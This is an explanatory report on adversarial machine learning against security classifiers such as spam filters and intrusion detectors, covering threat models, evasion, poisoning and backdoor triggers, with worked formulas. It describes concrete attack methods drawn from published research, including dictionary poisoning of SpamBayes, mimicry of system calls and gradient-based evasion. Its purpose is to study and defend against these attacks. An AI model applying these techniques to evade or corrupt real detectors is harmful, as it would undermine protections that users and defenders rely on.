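# How the benign data distribution constrains attacks on machine learning classifiers

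## What is the benign data distribution, and why does it matter to an attacker?

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. A machine learning classifier learns how to do this from examples, whereas older programs followed rules written by hand. Security teams use machine learning classifiers to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, such as spam from ordinary email, intrusions from everyday network traffic, and malware from legitimate software. Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on these systems. The harmful inputs come from the attacker, but the harmless ones mostly come from people who are neither attacking nor defending the system, and what those people send limits what both attackers and defenders can do.

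### A spam filter

Spam filtering is the usual example, partly for historical reasons. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) lists spam detectors among the first uses of machine learning in cyber security, and therefore among the first to be attacked.

A spam filter learns from a training set of past messages, each labeled as spam or "ham" (legitimate mail). SpamBayes, a statistical filter that researchers have attacked in detail, gives every token (a word or symbol) in the training set a score based on how often it occurred in spam and in ham. When a new message arrives, SpamBayes combines the scores of its tokens into one number, assuming the scores are independent, and compares that number with two thresholds. A message above the higher threshold counts as spam, one below the lower threshold counts as ham, and one in between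 is marked "unsure". *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) points out that the only distinction that matters in most systems in practice is whether the user will see a message.

The filter makes a false positive when it flags a legitimate message as spam, and a false negative when it lets a spam message through. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also flags more legitimate mail. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) treats losing legitimate email as much more harmful than letting spam through, and compares filters only at settings that flag at most 10% of legitimate email. Barreno and colleagues consider even a 10% false-positive rate unusable for a spam filter. Every defender therefore has a false-positive budget, which is the largest share of benign inputs that the defender can tolerate flagging.

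### Two sources of data

The benign distribution, B, is the probability distribution of the legitimate inputs that a classifier meets. For a spam filter, B gives each possible legitimate message the probability that it will be the next legitimate message to arrive. Nobody can write out all these probabilities, and the defender has only a sample from B, the legitimate mail in the training set.

The malicious distribution, M, is the same kind of object for harmful inputs, and the attacker largely chooses it. The base rate, p, is the share of all inputs that are malicious. Traffic as a whole is then the mixture

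(1−p)B + pM.

The next message in this mixture comes from M with probability p and from B otherwise. In the public email collection that Biggio and colleagues used, which has 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spam messages, p is about two thirds. In other settings p can be tiny, and then most alarms may be false even when the classifier is accurate.

For a fixed threshold, the false-positive rate depends only on B and the false-negative rate only on M. A defender can therefore measure the false-positive rate from legitimate mail without knowing anything about the attacker, but their estimate of the false-negative rate is only as accurate as their guess about what the attacker will send.

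### Stationarity

Most learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that the data a classifier meets later come from the same distribution as its training data. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) explains that nobody can minimise errors on messages that have not arrived yet, but that minimising errors on the training set is a reasonable substitute if the future resembles the past. Developers usually test a classifier by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the data and check the classifier against it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists this technique among those that also assume stationarity.

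A classifier's measured accuracy holds only for data like the data it learned from, so an attacker has reason to send data with a different distribution. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) distinguishes two ways to do this. The attacker can send unusual inputs, such as a stop sign altered so that an image classifier misreads it, or search for a single input that causes a mistake and send it every time. For example, a filter that misses one in a thousand randomly drawn spam messages will miss every message from a spammer who finds one that gets through and sends only that one.

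Both methods change M and leave B unchanged. Biggio and colleagues make the same assumption in their model of data under attack, where stationarity still holds for data the attacker does not manipulate. In their spam example, the attacker can modify every spam message but no legitimate ones, so legitimate mail keeps the distribution it had during training.

That is partly a convenience. Legitimate mail also drifts over time without an attacker, as the same authors note, and a filter that never adapts will become less accurate. Retraining on recent messages deals with the drift, but Barreno and colleagues observed in 2006 that a system that keeps learning gives an adversary a chance to shape how its rule changes, perhaps slowly enough that nobody notices.

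### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Evasion means altering or choosing an input at test time so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, without changing the classifier itself. Spammers do this by misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of ordinary mail. Biggio and colleagues simulated this against two common kinds of filter, using 10,000 emails for training and the next 10,000 for testing, with an attacker who knew the weight each filter gave each word. After 30 to 50 word changes per message, depending on the filter, all the spam got through. Like this one, tests of evasion usually start from naturally occurring examples that the researcher then modifies. *A Research Agenda* (2019) objects that such a test is not truly a worst case, because it leaves the starting point to chance, while a real attacker can choose it.

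Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the learned classifier errs. The poison fraction, written η, is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. Some poisoning aims to cause false negatives. In an example from the 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words appear treats the two as identical, so if the harmless version enters the training set as ham, the later pitch looks like ham as well. Poisoning can also aim to cause false positives. The same researchers filled attack emails with whole dictionaries of ordinary words, and after retraining, SpamBayes treated those words as signs of spam and began to flag legitimate mail. A list of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet,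 an old network of discussion groups, did considerably more damage than an English dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people use. The attack worked better the closer the attacker's vocabulary came to B.

A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes the classifier err only on inputs carrying a chosen pattern, called the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the method to a 2017 attack called BadNets, in which the attacker added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a target class. The classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. The attacker needs access to the training data to plant the trigger, and later to the input they want misclassified to add the trigger there. According to NIST, the trigger also has to be rare in normal operation, or it would disrupt the system's ordinary performance and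 make users suspicious. In this report's terms, the trigger must have a very low probability under B.

### Where benign data binds the attacker

Benign data affects all of these attacks in three ways. It limits how much the defender can block, disguised inputs must resemble it, and training on it moves the model back towards correct classifications.

A defender can block only so many legitimate messages, and that limit determines how much room an attacker has. Where legitimate messages are common, flagging would block too many of them, so a harmful message that falls among them gets through. An attacker can also exploit the limit by making the filter block legitimate mail. If enough real mail goes to the spam folder, the user is likely to turn the filter off and will then see the spammer's advertisements.

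Making an attack resemble benign data requires some knowledge of that data and can make the attack less effective. The words that most help a spam message get past a filter are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, so the attacker needs to know something about the benign distribution B to choose them. Barreno and colleagues remark that an obfuscated advertisement may generate fewer sales, which limits how much obfuscation is worthwhile. The problem is harder for someone attacking an intrusion detector, because the disguised program still has to run.

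The pull on the trained model matters for poisoning, and the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues puts a number on it for one simple detector. This detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and flags anything outside. It then retrains on whatever fell inside. The attacker wants it to accept some point that lies outside, and the best strategy is to place inputs right at the edge of the sphere on the side facing that point, so that the average, and the sphere with it, creeps over. If the detector starts with no legitimate data, a single attack input can move the centre by a full radius. If it starts with N legitimate points, then moving the centre by D radii takes at least

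N(e^D − 1)

attack inputs. With 1,000 legitimate points, a shift of one radius costs about 1,720 inputs and a shift of a tenth of a radius about 105. The attacker's bill grows in proportion to the legitimate data already there, and exponentially with the distance.

This formula is a limited guide because it describes a deliberately naive detector, which its inventors offer as an illustration, and assumes that every input after the start comes from the attacker. The strength of the pull also depends a good deal on the learning method. In the dictionary experiments, SpamBayes was initially trained on 10,000 messages, half of them legitimate, yet relatively few attack emails were enough to severely reduce its accuracy.

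### Can the attacker change B, or only M?

How strongly these constraints hold depends on whether the attacker can alter legitimate data. If the attacker can change only M, the defender can set the threshold from data that nobody has tampered with, and the distribution that malicious inputs must imitate stays fixed. If the attacker can also change B, or what the defender takes to be B, both the threshold and the distribution to imitate can shift.

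A spammer does not write other people's email, but may still be able to influence the benign data. The defender works from a sample of B, and an attacker may be able to slip messages into that sample, as the watch seller did. NIST reports large-scale attempts to poison the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails. Occasionally an attacker can shift B itself. Barreno and colleagues describe a hypothetical spammer who forges a victim's address as the sender of a large campaign. The victim then receives many bounce notices, holiday replies and angry complaints. These messages are not spam and the spammer did not write them, but they make the victim's legitimate mail look quite different.

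An attacker confined to M can still harm legitimate mail. In the dictionary attack, every poisoned message entered the training set correctly labeled as spam, but the filter still misclassified ham. The harm therefore depends on both what data the attacker can control and how the learning method uses it. Threat models, which are formal statements of an attacker's goals and powers, make different assumptions about what the attacker can control.

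### A numerical example

Suppose a filter gives each input a single score, where higher means more suspicious, and the scores of benign inputs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The defender estimates this mean and standard deviation from benign training data and flags any input that scores more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The filter then wrongly flags about one benign input in a thousand, which is the highest false-positive rate the defender will accept.

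The attacker has an input that does what they want, but it scores 4, and the filter blocks anything above 3.09. An evasion attack would change the input until it scores below 3.09, though the changes might stop it from doing what the attacker wants. A poisoning attack would leave the input alone and corrupt the training data, raising the estimated mean or standard deviation until the threshold is high enough to let a 4 through. This filter resembles a one-dimensional version of the sphere detector that blocks only high scores. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and a different distribution would give a different threshold for the same 0.1% budget.

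## How do threat models say who controls the data?

In a threat model for attacks on a classifier, the attacker's powers are mostly forms of control over data: which inputs the attacker writes, whether those inputs reach the training set, and how freely the attacker can shape them. Researchers have formalised this control in several ways, and most versions include an assumption about the benign distribution B, usually that the attacker does not change it. The assumption is easy to miss because it often appears as a zero in a table or a step that copies legitimate data unchanged.

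### The exploratory and causative games

Barreno and colleagues (2010) model an attack as a game in which the defender chooses how to learn and the attacker chooses data. In an exploratory attack, such as evasion, the attacker looks for inputs that the trained classifier gets wrong, without influencing training. A causative attack is a poisoning attack, in which the attacker influences the training data.

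The exploratory game has these steps:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for generating test inputs.
3. The environment produces a training set from a fixed distribution, which the players may not know.
4. The algorithm turns the training set into a classifier.
5. The attacker's procedure uses whatever the attacker knows about the training set and the classifier to produce an evaluation distribution, and the test inputs come from that distribution.
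6. Each test input carries a cost, which depends on the input, its true class and the classifier's answer. The total is the defender's loss and, in the simplest version, the attacker's gain.

The attacker commits to a procedure at step 2, but the procedure runs at step 5, after training, so it can adapt to the particular classifier that training produced. An attacker who has no copy of the classifier may still be able to send it inputs and observe its outputs, which Barreno and colleagues call probing.

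In the causative game, the attacker chooses two procedures at step 2, one that sets the training distribution at step 3 and one that sets the evaluation distribution at step 5. The attacker can therefore use training to prepare the classifier for later inputs. Barreno and colleagues cite an attack that Newsome and colleagues devised in 2006 against Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise viruses that change their own code. The attacker puts the same irrelevant features into every malicious sample that Polygraph trains on. The resulting signature requires those features, and the attacker then releases versions without them. The attacker changes M both during and after training but leaves B unchanged.

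The formal game does not require that restraint. The attacker's procedures return whole distributions over inputs and classes, so in principle an attacker could replace legitimate mail as well as spam. Barreno and colleagues let the application determine how much control the attacker actually has. For example, routers may alter or reorder an attacker's packets, and a defender who carefully labels training data by hand prevents the attacker from choosing the labels. If an attacker has arbitrary control over all the training data, the defender can learn little from it. A useful threat model has to specify how much of the data the attacker controls, and which part.

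The order of moves also matters. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must go first. An attack procedure that ignores the defender's classifier produces inputs from a fixed distribution, which the defender can sample and train on. At step 5 of the exploratory game the attacker goes second, so the inputs can depend on the classifier and the defender has no fixed distribution to study. Real systems often repeat the game. If a filter retrains on recent mail, for example, a message that evades it this month can poison its training data next month.

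### Limits on what the attacker can change

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) specifies these restrictions with two systems in mind, SpamBayes and a detector for Abilene, an American research network. The detector looked for unusual traffic volumes to catch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic.

Under the insertion model, the attacker controls a few data points completely and cannot change the rest. This suits spam, because a spammer can write any message but can get only a limited number into the training set. The attack is measured by the number of messages inserted, or equivalently by the poison fraction η. Under the alteration model, the attacker can change many or all of the data points, but only by a limited amount. This suits the Abilene detector, where each data point records how much traffic crossed each of 54 links during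 one time slot. An attacker cannot insert an extra time slot, and cannot fully control an existing one because everyone else on the network is sending traffic too. They can, however, add traffic to every slot, and the attack is measured by the amount added. In one experiment, an attacker who could see only the traffic on the link where they entered the network raised average link traffic by 10%, and the share of later denial-of-service attacks that the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%.

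An attacker's control also varies among features, the measured properties that a classifier uses. A spammer chooses every word of a message but cannot control exactly when it arrives or what information mail servers add on the way. SpamBayes records only whether a token occurs, so repeating a word gains the attacker nothing. But a single email can contain a whole dictionary and shift the scores of all those words at once, which is why the dictionary attack worked. The Abilene detector has few features, but each can take a wide range of values, so an attacker can raise one link's traffic volume up to the link's physical capacity. Huang and colleagues assumed that this attacker could not delay or discard other people's traffic and would not falsify the network's own traffic reports for fear of discovery, so the attacker could only add traffic.

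Control over labels depends on who assigns them. Individuals and small organizations run SpamBayes on their own mail and have no reason to mislabel it, so an attacker who wants a wrong label has to trick the user. Huang and colleagues thought it hard to trick someone into marking spam as legitimate, but more realistic to trick them into marking a legitimate message as spam, for example by scrambling it and adding spam-like content. They therefore set aside attacks that need spam to be labeled legitimate and built the dictionary attack, which uses messages that a user would readily call spam. The Abilene detector trains without labels, so attacking it doesn't require a labeling mistake.

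The class limit restricts the attacker to one class of data. Huang and colleagues confine outsiders to the malicious class, arguing that people outside a system can usually create only malicious data. In email, for example, an outsider normally cannot edit or delete the legitimate mail that other people send, and anything the outsider sends will count as malicious if the defender labels it correctly. An insider, such as an employee with access to stored mail, could also alter the legitimate class, but Huang and colleagues leave insiders to future work.

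This reasoning assumes that benign senders act independently of the attacker and that the attacker's own contributions are labeled correctly, but neither assumption always holds. For example, a user might honestly file the watch seller's harmless first message as ham. The Abilene attacker fits the class limit even less well. Each time slot in the training data mixes the attacker's traffic with other people's, and the detector treats all of it as normal, so the attacker changes what the defender takes to be B just by sending traffic.

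So the class limit is safest read as a claim about who can edit other people's inputs, and a defender cannot infer from it that the benign training data is clean. The limit also goes against the usual security practice of overestimating an attacker when in doubt, which Barreno and colleagues say they follow. Huang and colleagues want researchers to justify each restriction for the particular application. That seems right here, since the limit is reasonable for one person's inbox but doubtful for unlabeled network traffic.

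### A variable for manipulated samples

Biggio and colleagues turn restrictions like these into a probability model. Each sample has features X (for an email, which words it contains), a class Y (legitimate or malicious), and a true-or-false variable A, which is true if the attacker manipulated the sample. To generate a sample, one first draws its class, then whether the attacker manipulated it, and then its features:

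p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A).

Here p followed by brackets means a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The base rate p is p(Y = malicious). Each class is a mixture of manipulated and untouched samples:

p(X | Y) = p(A = true | Y) p(X | Y, A = true) + p(A = false | Y) p(X | Y, A = false).

For untouched samples, Biggio and colleagues keep the stationarity assumption, so these follow the same distribution as the data, D, that the designer collected before any attack:

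p(X | Y, A = false) = p_D(X | Y).

For the legitimate class, the right-hand side is B. Let a be the share of legitimate samples that the attacker manipulates, p(A = true | Y = legitimate), and let B* be the distribution of those manipulated samples. The legitimate class as a whole is then

(1−a)B + aB*.

Keeping this equal to B requires assuming that untouched legitimate data stays as it was and that a is zero. Biggio and colleagues set a to zero for both training and test data in all three of their worked examples. One is the spam example described earlier, and the other two show how much harm an attacker can do without manipulating any legitimate data.

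One of them is a system that checks a person's identity by comparing their face and fingerprint with stored records and combining the two match scores. Impostors make up the malicious class. To simulate a perfect fake fingerprint, Biggio and colleagues replaced an impostor's fingerprint score with the real user's score, so one feature of the malicious input came directly from B. With the system set to accept 90% of genuine users, the fake fingerprint raised the share of impostors accepted from 0.1% to about 70%, and a fake face raised it to 10%. The system still accepted 90% of genuine users because the attack did not change their data. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect fakes may be too pessimistic.

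The remaining example is an intrusion detector that learns from unlabeled network traffic and assumes the traffic is normal. The attacker adds packets with the same bytes as a real intrusion in shuffled order, so that they do no harm and attract no attention. In the model, these packets belong to the malicious class with A = true, and a is still zero. But the detector has no malicious class during training and learns everything as normal. Y records what a sample really is, whatever the defender believes, so B can be intact while the defender's estimate of B is wrong.

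How much poisoned training data harms detection depends on the detector. Biggio and colleagues trained theirs on 20,000 legitimate packets plus a growing number of poisoned ones, and compared two values of a setting that controls how closely the learned boundary follows individual training samples. The value that performed slightly better without an attack became the worse one once the attacker supplied about 1% of the training data. The other value gave a smoother boundary, and its performance hardly changed until the attacker's share passed 30%.

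The filter from the earlier numerical example, which flags scores more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the attacker supplies 5% of its supposedly benign training data, and all of these inputs score 4. The estimated mean rises from 0 to 0.2 and the estimated standard deviation from 1 to about 1.31, which moves the threshold from 3.09 to about 4.24. The attacker's input, which scores 4, now gets through, although no legitimate score has changed.

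Legitimate data also changes without any attacker. To model this, Biggio and colleagues add a time t and allow the untouched part, p(X, Y, A = false, t), to vary with it. The manipulated part, p(X, Y, A = true, t), then becomes a function of the untouched part. For example, if legitimate mail in an office starts to mention a new project often, a spammer who imitates that mail will start to mention it too, so the attack changes because B has changed. To assess the classifier's security at time t, a designer should therefore test it against attacks that imitate B at time t.

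This requires someone to tell drift from manipulation, which is sometimes hard. For example, the spammer who forges a victim's address causes bounce notices and angry replies, which are legitimate mail even though the attack produced them. A designer who marks them A = false has modelled an attack as ordinary drift. Marking them A = true seems more accurate, but then a is no longer zero.

### Who supplies the starting input?

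Gilmer and colleagues found that nearly every paper they surveyed on defending image classifiers used the same rules. The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data distribution and may change it slightly, within a limit on some measure of distance, such as the largest change to any one pixel. Researchers then report how often the classifier gets the altered images wrong. The environment therefore determines the starting image, and the attacker can reach only images close to it.

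Many attackers can do more than slightly change an input chosen for them. A spammer, for example, can write a new message. Gilmer and colleagues therefore sort attackers into five classes by their action space, the set of inputs they are free to submit.

An attacker restricted to either indistinguishable or content-preserving perturbations starts from a random draw. Indistinguishable perturbations must be undetectable to humans, while content-preserving perturbations may change anything as long as the content survives. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match might use content-preserving perturbations to get it past software that recognises copyrighted video. The pirate cannot substitute a different match, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border.

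The other three action spaces let the attacker create the input from scratch. A non-suspicious input only has to look real to a person. For example, someone on a banned list might disguise their face to get past a camera while guards who do not know the faces on the list watch for anything odd. A content-constrained input has to deliver something, such as an advertisement in spam or working code in malware. An unconstrained input can be anything, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

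B limits these attackers in different ways. An attacker who starts from a random draw depends on what the data distribution supplies. An attacker who needs a non-suspicious input has to satisfy a human observer, who knows roughly what ordinary inputs look like and will notice an improbable one. B matters for content-constrained and unconstrained inputs mainly because the classifier learned from it. A spammer, for example, needs the filter to classify a message as legitimate, even if the reader can tell it is spam.

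In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change to an input. Subtlety often helps, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can usually make a cruder one or start from a different input. Surveys of practice are a broader check on whether attackers need indistinguishable changes than a search for examples.

A defence can do well under narrow rules and fail completely under wider ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken it within the limit on pixel changes it was designed for. When they changed background pixels without limit but kept the digit readable, the classifier failed on every image. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle. This attack used no information about the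 model's workings or training data, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with similarly wide rules. Defenders submit classifiers that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get full access to each classifier and may submit any image that human judges unanimously consider a clear picture of a bird or of a bicycle. One confident wrong answer breaks a classifier, and the first to survive 90 days wins the main prize. Since a classifier that always abstained would never be wrong, each one must also correctly label 80% of a private set of ordinary images, a requirement that works much like a false-positive budget.

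### Repeating one mistake

An attacker who can choose the starting input can also submit the same one more than once. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. The next year, in *A Research Agenda*, Gilmer's co-author Ian Goodfellow worked out how much an attacker gains by resubmitting an input the classifier got wrong. Standard tests do not measure this gain, because they draw each test input independently.

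Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of inputs from B, a distribution of ordinary photographs, and any wrong answer serves the attacker. An attacker who submits n independent draws from B finds at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 63% for 100 draws and 95% for 300. The attacker can then keep resubmitting an image that caused an error. If the classifier has not changed and always gives the same answer to the same input, it errs every time, even though its error rate on B is still 1%.

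For a spam filter, the draws would have to come from the spammer's own messages, since an error on a message from B only blocks legitimate mail. The calculation is the same, with the false-negative rate in place of the 1%.

If a classifier has an error rate of r, an attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find the first mistake. *A Research Agenda* applies this to an image classifier with 2% error that receives 10,000 inputs from one attacker. The attacker finds a mistake after about 50 tries and resubmits it for the other 9,950, for a total error rate of 99.5%. To keep the total down to 5%, the classifier would need an error rate on ordinary data of about one in 10,000, and a longer deployment would require an even lower one. Adding randomness to the classifier's answers gives only limited protection. If the right answer is not the most likely one for some input, an attacker who finds that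 input and keeps submitting it will succeed more than half the time.

Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about what to do. Gilmer and colleagues recommend reducing errors on ordinary data, and argue that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. In a passage of the same paper that gives his own view, Goodfellow replies that this volume is usually irrelevant. He cares more about whether attackers can find an error easily, whether they can repeat it, and whether it also works on other models. He would weigh accuracy on ordinary data against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are present, a quantity close to the base rate p. In one comparison he cites, a defended image classifier was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using a particular method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

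Goodfellow's argument is stronger where attackers lose little by failing. Someone who wants to spread a faked photograph can upload many versions from anonymous accounts, see which ones a detector misses, and publish one of those widely. A low error rate gives much more protection where failed attempts are risky. At a guarded entrance with face recognition, a person who keeps coming back in different patterned glasses is likely to get arrested, unless they can buy the same software and look for a mistake at home. Goodfellow suggests using a classifier that keeps changing after deployment, so that an old mistake may stop working. But if it changes by retraining on the inputs it receives, the attacker has a chance to poison it.

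### What an attacker controls in five kinds of data

A threat model for a particular system must specify what the attacker can add, alter, label and remove. Removal is easy to overlook, but learning theorists treat an attacker who can choose which benign examples to remove ("nasty noise") as stronger than one who cannot ("malicious noise").

In the table below, the rows for email and backbone traffic follow the two cases Huang and colleagues studied. Malware feeds are streams of suspicious files or traffic from which security companies build detectors. Barreno and colleagues discuss a close parallel, Autograph, a system that wrote rules for blocking worms. Autograph treated a computer that scanned the network as infected and derived rules from that computer's traffic. Chung and Mok showed that an attacker could deliberately scan the network and then send packets resembling legitimate requests,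 which led Autograph to block the legitimate requests too. The attacker could not assign labels directly but knew what behaviour would cause Autograph to assign one.

For user feedback, Huang and colleagues note that large webmail services may have many malicious users, who can deliberately mislabel messages. The entries for web-scraped data depend on who can publish and edit web pages, and on how the collector selects pages and derives labels.

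| Data | Add | Alter | Label | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Any message, but only so many | The content of their own messages; not other people's mail | Only by tricking the user, more easily towards "spam" than towards "ham" | Nothing that others sent |
| Backbone traffic | Extra traffic up to link capacity, but no new time slots | Every time slot, by a limited amount and only upwards | No labels to control; the detector treats training traffic as normal | Nothing that others sent |
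| Malware feeds | Their own files, or traffic from computers they control | Their own samples, including irrelevant features | Indirectly, through behaviour that triggers a label | Their own future samples, by withholding them |
| Web-scraped data | Pages and images on any site where they can publish | Pages they own, and pages open to public editing | Captions and tags they write, if the collector uses these as labels | Pages they own, if they act before collection |
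| User feedback | Reports and ratings from accounts they open | Their own reports, if the service allows edits | Directly, since the feedback is the label | Their own reports, if the service allows it |

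## What must a malicious input look like to pass as benign?

In an evasion attack, the benign distribution B and the defender's threshold are fixed, and the attacker can change only the input they send. How much they have to change it depends partly on how many false alarms the defender can tolerate.

### False alarms and the base rate

Suppose a classifier receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are malicious, so the base rate p is 0.01%. It detects 90% of the malicious inputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones. Each day it raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. False alarms outnumber true ones because almost all the inputs are benign. The base-rate fallacy is to overlook this and assume that an alarm is probably right because the classifier is accurate.

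With a detection rate of d and a false-positive rate of α, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1−p)α).

Better detection hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if the classifier caught all 100 malicious inputs, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at 90% detection, the false-positive rate α would have to fall to about 0.009%, or nine false alarms per 100,000 benign inputs.

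A lower false-positive rate requires a higher threshold, which makes evasion easier. The table shows this for the filter in the earlier numerical example, where benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker's input scores 4.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Threshold | How far the attacker must lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1.64 | 2.36 |
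| 1% | 10,000 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.009% | 90 | 3.75 | 0.25 |

A wider spread of benign scores also helps the attacker. If their standard deviation were 2, a budget of 0.1% would put the threshold at 6.18, and the attacker's input would pass unchanged. The defender could block everything above 4, but this would flag about 2.3% of benign inputs, or almost 23,000 a day, compared with about 32 a day when the standard deviation is 1. An attacker who can choose between targets should therefore prefer one whose legitimate traffic varies more in what the classifier measures.

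### The cheapest input that gets through

Let x⁰ be the input the attacker would send if there were no classifier, x the input they actually send, and c(x⁰, x) the cost of sending x instead. The classifier gives x a suspicion score g(x) and flags it if the score reaches the threshold τ. The attacker's problem is to

minimise c(x⁰, x)

subject to g(x) < τ, with x still doing what the attacker wants.

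Changing x⁰ to pass as benign may take programming time, enlarge the file or reduce sales. The benign distribution B affects the problem through τ, which the defender sets to stay within the false-positive budget, and through g, which the classifier learned partly from benign examples. If x⁰ already scores below τ, the attacker doesn't need to change it. How much the attacker must sacrifice also depends on who picks x⁰ and how close together harmful and harmless inputs lie.

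Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first work in adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks on linear spam filters, which add up a weight for each word. Lowd and Meek soon studied such attacks too. A few well-chosen changes to a spam email fooled these filters without making it much harder to read. Dalvi and colleagues treated the problem as a game in which the defender works out the attacker's best change and adjusts the classifier in advance.

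B limits how far the defender can lower the threshold. In the numerical example, a defender who knows that the attacker can take one point off the score should flag everything from 3 upwards, which raises false alarms only from 1,000 to about 1,350 a day. If the attacker can take off two points, the threshold has to come down to 2, and false alarms rise to almost 23,000 a day, which is probably more than the defender can handle.

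### Imitating a benign statistic

An attacker only has to make x look benign in the measurements the detector takes, so x need not be a probable input under B. Barreno and colleagues describe several attacks that do this by copying a statistic of benign data.

Some intrusion detectors monitor system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. One, stide, learns which short sequences of calls occur in normal operation and treats unfamiliar ones as suspicious. It examines only a fixed number of consecutive calls at a time, called its window. In 2002, Tan and colleagues modified attacks on two programs, passwd and traceroute, so that they achieved the same goals through different calls. The modified attacks still contained sequences that never occur in normal operation, but even the shortest of these was longer than the window,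 so stide could not detect them.

Suppose normal programs sometimes make the calls A, B, C in a row and sometimes B, C, D, but never A, B, C, D. A detector with a window of three calls would miss an attack that makes the calls A, B, C, D, because both of its three-call sequences also occur in normal programs. A window of four would catch the attack but also produce more false positives, because any four-call sequence that contains an unfamiliar three-call sequence is itself unfamiliar, and so are some whose three-call sequences are all familiar.

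An attacker who imitates system calls must find another way to get the same result using familiar pieces, which may be impossible for some attacks. Wagner and Soto, independently of Tan and colleagues, developed a way to check this for a similar system called pH. They used finite automata, which compactly describe sets of sequences. The monitor is vulnerable if it accepts any sequence that achieves the attack. Barreno and colleagues conclude that a detector can do well against a known attack and still miss a modified version. Tan and colleagues later also disguised attacks as less severe ones, which could help an attacker who cannot avoid raising an alarm.

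In polymorphic blending, the attacker encrypts an attack so that its packets look statistically identical to normal traffic, for example in how often short sequences of bytes occur. Fogla and Lee developed a formal method for generating such attacks in 2006. The attacker needs a sample of the target's normal traffic to know which frequencies to match. The attack must also include code to decrypt itself on arrival, which takes up space and adds bytes that the attacker has to blend in as well.

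In good-word attacks, spammers copy the word frequencies of ordinary mail by adding words typical of it. The main drawbacks for the spammer are longer messages and the effort of finding the right words. Biggio and Roli note that spammers often guess the words from a reference vocabulary.

Spammers can also avoid the measurement altogether. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images to defeat that software, much as websites distort letters in puzzles to keep out bots. Defenders next built filters that learned from the visual features of spam images, and the volume of image spam has since declined.

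Benign inputs are easiest to imitate when the detector relies on features that have little to do with the harm. Barreno and colleagues cite a study by Mahoney and Chan of a widely used dataset for testing intrusion detectors. The dataset contained accidental differences between attack traffic and normal traffic, and a detector could learn to separate the two by these alone. An attacker can remove such differences without changing the part of the attack that does damage. Other features are harder to fake, such as the address of the target system in a web request, which may be difficult to disguise even though other parts of the request are easy to change.

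### Aiming for the dense part of B

All these attackers know which statistic to copy. An attacker who is less sure can instead aim for regions where benign inputs are common. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared at a conference in 2013) gives a method for this.

They fix the cost and minimise the score:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x⁰, x) ≤ d_max.

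Here d measures how far x is from the original input x⁰, and d_max is the largest change the attacker will accept. They prefer this version because an input that only just passes will fail if the defender lowers the threshold slightly. To solve it, the attacker uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes x a little in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step takes x further than d_max from x⁰, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

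Gradient descent can get stuck at a point where every small change raises the score but the classifier still flags the input. It can also move into a region with almost no training data. Training does little to determine the classifier's scores in such a region, since mistakes there hardly affect its measured error. This is a particular problem for an attacker who has only an estimate ĝ of g, because ĝ and the real classifier may differ there.

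Biggio and colleagues therefore subtract a term that is larger where benign data are dense, and minimise

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − x_i)/h),

again with d(x⁰, x) ≤ d_max. The sum runs over the n benign samples x_i that the attacker has collected. The function k is close to 1 when x is near x_i and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and h sets how quickly it falls. The average of these values is an estimate of the benign density at x, up to a scale factor. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about density compared with the score. At λ = 0 the attacker ignores B and follows the score alone.

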